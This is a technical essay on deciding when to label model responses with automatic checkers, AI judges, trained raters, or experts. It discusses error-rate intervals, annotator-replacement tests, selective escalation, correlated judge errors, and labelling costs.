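A judge may be unable to apply even a precise rubric. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) tested whether language models could replace human raters on ten datasets, including one on features of skin lesions that may indicate melanoma. All the models that could read images did well enough on colour, such as whether a lesion had a bluish glow, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. The simple rule would send both kinds of question to a judge. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at shapes, but a developer can't tell from the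 rubric which features a judge can assess. Similarly, GPT-4o gave passing marks to three legal judgments that the examining committee failed, even though it had the committee's own criteria.

An automatic checker may measure only a proxy for the quality that matters. For example, a clinic that wants leaflets its patients can understand could use a readability formula based on syllable counts and sentence lengths. The formula would give "Take two at ten and ten at two" an excellent score, even though the instruction is confusing. Like other proxies, the formula is useful only for rejecting leaflets, not for approving them.

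A judge may also be much less accurate on a class of query that nobody has tested it on. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses, a task where guessing would score 50%. Their average accuracy was 92% on RewardBench, a general benchmark, but 71% on PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety. Some of the difference may come from the reference labels, since people often disagree about safety. Still, a developer who had tested the judges only on RewardBench would have expected about one error in twelve, but more than one in four of their verdicts on the safety pairs differed from the reference labels.

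Finally, a person may have to be accountable for a decision, however accurate the AI judge is, and that person needs time to examine it. A pharmacist who has to approve 400 answers in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is probably too little time to notice what an answer leaves out.

### The amended rule

The simple rule needs to take account of measured errors:

- Use an automatic checker if qualified people would accept nearly everything it passes and reject nearly everything it fails.
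- Use an AI judge if trusted labels on the current model's responses to the same class show that its error rates are low enough for the purpose.
- Use people for everything else, and experts where the verdict depends on knowledge that other raters lack.
- If someone has to answer for a decision, have that person make it, with enough time to disagree with the judge.

A precise rubric is still useful for deciding which classes are worth testing with a judge first. But people have to label a sample of every class, including those that checkers and judges can handle, to show that the cheaper source works.

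### How to assign a class

1. Define the classes by subject and by the question that the label answers. Begin with a few broad ones, since each needs its own trusted labels, and split a class if the errors turn out to be concentrated in one part of it.
2. Have trusted people label a random sample of the current model's responses in each class, with two people labelling some of the same responses. If the two often disagree, test whether the rubric is under-specified before blaming the judge.
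3. Run the candidate checkers and judges on the same responses, and calculate TPR, FPR and J for each, with a confidence interval.
4. Assign the class to the cheapest source that meets a standard set in advance, using the lower end of the interval for J.
5. Have people regularly relabel a random sample of verdicts, including ones that the judge gave with confidence.
6. Repeat the measurement when the model, the judge, its instructions or the rubric changes.

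The standard a judge must meet depends on how its labels will be used. For training, a J slightly above zero is too low, because judges with a J of 0.62 on a fixed test may have made a model worse in one experiment. For comparing two models, the judge also needs similar error rates on both. If the developer only wants to know a class's pass rate, a judge that fails the standard can still reduce the number of human labels needed, though by at most half if the judge is less accurate than the model it grades.

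The approximate 95% interval for J is

J ± 1.96 · √[TPR(1 − TPR) / m₁ + FPR(1 − FPR) / m₀]

where m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable responses in the sample. For a judge with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.5, tested on 50 responses of each kind, J is 0.20 and the square root is √(0.0042 + 0.0050), or about 0.096. The interval therefore runs from about 0.01 to 0.39. It excludes zero, but the judge could still be almost useless.

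| Responses of each kind | TPR 0.7, FPR 0.5 (J = 0.20) | TPR 0.9, FPR 0.1 (J = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 to 0.39 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.07 to 0.33 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| 200 | 0.11 to 0.29 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| 400 | 0.13 to 0.27 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

Fifty responses of each kind are enough to recognise a good judge but too few to measure a poor one precisely. Even so, a developer who needs a J of at least 0.6 can reject the judge in the middle column.

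If 5% of responses are unacceptable, finding 50 of them takes a random sample of about 1,000, which can be expensive to label. Labelling mainly the responses that the judge flagged would turn up more unacceptable ones, but it would reveal little about those the judge missed. The judge that caught 30 of 50 unsafe responses passed 875 responses, including the 20 it missed, and a random sample of 100 from those 875 would contain only two or three unsafe ones.

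Testing many classes also makes it more likely that a bad judge will look good in at least one of them. If its true J is zero in each of 20 classes, there is about a 40% chance that at least one interval will lie entirely above zero. A developer can guard against this by retesting any surprisingly good result on a new sample.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Calculating J requires trusted labels, but for a question such as which of two stories is better, the only labels may come from raters who partly disagree. In that case, a replacement test checks whether the judge agrees with the raters about as well as they agree with one another.

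Calderon and colleagues leave out one rater at a time. For each item, they compare how well the judge and the omitted rater match the remaining raters. Let ρ(judge) be the share of items on which the judge matches them at least as well as the omitted rater does, and ρ(rater) the share on which the reverse is true. Ties count towards both. The judge beats that rater if a statistical test supports

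ρ(judge) > ρ(rater) − ε

and it passes if it beats at least half of the raters. The researchers recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

The allowance ε reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. These values make economic sense, but they allow a judge to pass while doing noticeably worse than the experts it would replace. A developer should choose a much smaller ε where mistakes are dangerous.

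At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets with some form of instructions. The exception was MT-Bench, the benchmark that had established AI judges as credible.

This test needs the same raters to label many of the same items, which crowdworkers often don't do. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, therefore compare groups of labels instead of individual raters. They draw three human labels for each item and calculate their agreement R with Krippendorff's alpha. They then replace one of the three with the judge's label and calculate the agreement again. By repeating this on many random samples of the items, they test whether agreement falls by less than

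0.1 · (1 − R)

When people agree closely, at 0.90, the judge may lower agreement by only 0.01. At 0.20 it may lower it by 0.08.

Judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations with one standard set of instructions, and in 95 with the best instructions for each. The judges included recent models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed on 16 of 20 datasets. But on one dataset about persuasion, replacing a human label with Gemini's lowered agreement from 0.31 to 0.06. About 100 items were often enough to reach a decision.

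Only one dataset, made up of small photographs of objects and animals, had reference labels that let Omar and colleagues check the test against the truth. The average rater was 94% accurate on these photographs. Eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

When people hardly agree, the test can pass a judge that answers at random. With such a judge, only one of the three pairs of labels in each group still agrees more than chance would produce, so R falls to about a third of its value. If R starts at 0.1, it falls by 0.067, which is within the allowance of 0.09. If it starts at 0.2, it falls by 0.133, well above the allowance of 0.08. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

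The results of both tests also depend on who the raters are, so an AI judge meant to replace pharmacists has to pass when compared with pharmacists, not lay raters.

### Choosing a source for each query

Some queries in a class are easier to judge than others, so a developer may save more by choosing the source query by query.

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce HyPER, a system that decides which preference labels should come from people. They built a dataset, MultiPref, of about 10,000 response pairs with labels from both crowdworkers and GPT-4. They then mixed the two kinds of label in different ways to make many training sets for reward models, which learn from preferences to score responses. According to Miranda's blog post *Hybrid preferences* (2024), a regression predicts a reward model's score on RewardBench from the number of human-labelled pairs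 with particular features, such as a long prompt or two similar responses. HyPER uses these predictions to pick the highest-scoring of many possible mixes without training a reward model on each.

Reward models trained on the chosen mixes scored 7 to 13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on only human or only AI labels. When the reward models had to pick the best of several responses on other benchmarks, the gain was 2 to 3%. HyPER chooses mixes to raise RewardBench scores, so the smaller gain is probably closer to what a developer could expect elsewhere. On MultiPref, a mix with about 37% human labels did better than human labels alone.

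Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex, for example because they set several requirements. Miranda suggests that simple prompts don't need a human label, while the most complex may be at least as hard for people as for a model. This explanation fits crowdworkers, but experts might be most useful on the hardest prompts. The best mix also depends on the judge. When Omar and colleagues replaced one of three human labels on MultiPref with one from Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.33, so a developer using a current judge may need fewer human labels than HyPER selected with GPT-4 as the judge.

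Another approach is to consult a stronger judge during training, only on doubtful cases. Reward models are fast because they return a number without writing out their reasoning, but they can be unreliable on responses unlike those they trained on. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a reward model from Llama-3.1-8B that also estimates how far a pair of responses is from its training data. If that distance exceeds a threshold, they send the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it answers. Their measure leaves out the other main source of doubt, disagreement among people about the pair, because a stronger judge can't settle it.

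The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark with 11,943 pairs, when the reward model worked alone, when 44% of pairs went to DeepSeek-R1, and when all of them did:

| Type of query | Reward model alone | 44% sent, most uncertain | 44% sent, at random | All sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 67.1% | 73.2% | 70.1% | 76.8% |
| Mathematics | 59.5% | 83.5% | 76.8% | 95.7% |
| Code | 54.2% | 78.3% | 69.9% | 87.8% |
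| Safety | 91.2% | 92.7% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| Average | 68.0% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 88.1% |

Sending the uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 worked better than sending random ones, and it took 3,007 seconds, compared with 5,642 for sending every pair. There was almost no improvement on safety, because DeepSeek-R1 was barely better at it than the reward model. Sending queries to a second source helps only if that source is more accurate on them, so a developer has to measure its accuracy separately for each class.

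The benefit in training was much smaller. A model trained with the reward model alone won 28.1% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark. Sending the most uncertain 18% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised that to 29.8%, while sending about as many randomly chosen pairs gave 28.5%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the most uncertain pairs could also go to people.

### Guaranteeing agreement by letting the judge abstain

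*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets an AI judge give a verdict only when it is confident enough. The developer chooses a target, such as at least 85% of the judge's verdicts matching human ones, and uses about 500 human labels to find how confident the judge must be to meet it.

The method starts with a very high confidence threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it uses the labelled items above the threshold to calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement between the judge and people. Suppose the permitted rate is 15%, 200 items are above the threshold, and the judge disagrees with people on 20 of them. At 90% confidence, the upper limit is about 13%, so the threshold can go lower. If the judge disagrees on 25 instead, the observed rate of 12.5% is still below 15%, but the upper limit is about 16%, so the method stops and uses the previous threshold.

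An AI judge's confidence is usually too high, even when the judge is accurate. Jung and colleagues get a better estimate by showing the judge a few examples of human preferences, repeating this with different sets of examples, and averaging the probabilities it gives to each answer. With GPT-4-turbo on the AlpacaEval benchmark, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 22 to under 10 percentage points.

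They also arranged three judges from cheapest to most expensive, each passing a query to the next if it isn't confident. If none is confident, the query gets no AI label and can go to a person. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement, the judges labelled 63% of queries and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. GPT-4-turbo made only 17.5% of those judgments. Labelling everything with GPT-4 gave about 78% agreement. Accepting every GPT-4 verdict with at least 85% confidence met the target in only one trial in a thousand.

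The guarantee depends on the calibration items being a random sample of the queries that the judges will label. It held when Jung and colleagues calibrated on responses from one group of models and tested on another, but they didn't test a new class of query. The guarantee is also an average over all accepted verdicts, so it can hold even if the judge is usually wrong on a small class. A developer can avoid this by calibrating each class separately, but each class then needs its own human labels. And because the method guarantees only agreement with people, it can't correct a mistake that the raters share with the judge.

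### Why agreement between judges can mislead

The safety judges tested on adversarial prompts often made the same mistakes, so having a person review only the cases where they disagreed would have missed some of those mistakes. Judges share errors on other tasks too.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The number of independent judges that would carry as much information as k correlated ones is

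n = k / [1 + (k − 1) · φ]

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With a φ of 0.391, nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. The majority vote was correct on 72.0% of all items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, but a developer would need trusted labels to identify that judge.

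Some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable, because the dataset includes many ambiguous questions on which people disagree. But Kohli also tested the nine judges on RewardBench, where the answers are more clear-cut, and found that they were worth only 2.0 independent judges. Having the judges reason step by step on the original task made their errors slightly more correlated, perhaps because they followed the same faulty reasoning.

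Newer, more accurate judges also make correlated errors. On RewardBench, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different companies shared their errors about as much as three Gemini models did. The errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but it raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier models alone reached 93.3%. The effective number measures how independent the errors are, so a panel with a high effective number can still contain many wrong votes.

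Treating correlated votes as independent can also make a difference between two sets of responses look more certain than it is. Ten judges comparing the same 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but the votes on each pair are correlated. On one part of RewardBench, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once. On mathematics questions, the choice of test almost never mattered.

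Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to estimate the judges' accuracy and their shared errors. Human auditors should therefore check some responses on which all the judges agree.

### Screening judges before anyone has labelled anything

Some faults in AI judges can be found without human labels. DeShong and colleagues had five AI judges score 1,200 responses from their dental coaching models on seven qualities, such as correctness and safety. They looked for missing or constant scores, compared the three judges that run on local hardware with the two commercial ones, and checked whether any judge favoured its own model family.

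Gemma-4-31B-it failed to return 137 of its 8,400 scores. GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response in four of the six response sets full marks for following instructions, so those scores couldn't distinguish between responses within those sets. Nearly all of the 35 responses examined that had hit the length limit ended in repeated, irrelevant or invented text. Most judges gave these 35 responses much lower scores for relevance, but Granite-4.2-30B's scores were hardly any lower.

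On six of the seven qualities, two of the local judges' agreement with the commercial judges was statistically indistinguishable, by rank correlation, from the commercial judges' agreement with each other. DeShong and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the judges were equally good. The commercial judges were also a weak standard, with a correlation of only 0.34 between their safety scores. Because judges share errors, the local judge most similar to a commercial model may also make the same mistakes.

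No dental expert has graded the responses, and a language model wrote the training examples and reference answers. The procedure can save experts' time by ruling out judges with obvious faults, but it can't show that the remaining judges are right.

### What the assignment costs

The following budget for 10,000 queries uses illustrative prices. The trained raters have practised with the rubric but have no professional qualification in the subject.

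| Source | Queries | Price per label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checker | 4,000 | $0.001 | $4 |
| AI judge | 3,500 | $0.02 | $70 |
| Trained raters | 1,500 | $2 | $3,000 |
| Experts | 1,000 | $50 | $50,000 |
| All | 10,000 | | $53,074 |

Having experts label everything would cost $500,000. But the lower figure assumes that every class is already in the right place, and finding that out costs money too. Suppose that the judge's queries fall into five classes, two of which require expert knowledge, and that 100 trusted labels are enough to test each source in each class:

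| Audit | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained raters test the automatic checker | 100 | $200 |
| Trained raters test the judge in three classes | 300 | $600 |
| Experts test the judge in two classes | 200 | $10,000 |
| Experts test the trained raters | 100 | $5,000 |
| A second expert relabels some of the first one's responses | 100 | $5,000 |
| All | 800 | $20,800 |

The total rises to $73,874, which is still about 15% of the cost of using experts throughout. The audits cost nearly 300 times as much as the judge's labels, and the developer has to pay for them again whenever a new model or judge requires a new test.

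One hundred labels are enough to find 50 unacceptable responses only if about half the responses are unacceptable. If the judge is assigned 700 queries that need expert knowledge, and 10% of the responses are unacceptable, finding 50 of them takes about 500 expert labels. At $50 each, those labels cost $25,000, while having experts label the whole class would cost $35,000. For a small class with few failures, it may be simpler to use experts for everything, unless the developer expects many more queries of the same kind.

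Experts account for 94% of the original budget, so the main way to lower it is to reduce the 1,000 queries they label. A cheaper judge would make almost no difference. With Jung and colleagues' method, experts could label 500 of the queries to calibrate a judge. If the judge could then label 60% of the other 500, roughly the share it handled on Chatbot Arena, the developer would save 300 expert labels, worth $15,000. On difficult medical or legal questions, the judge might be confident enough to label far fewer queries, or none.
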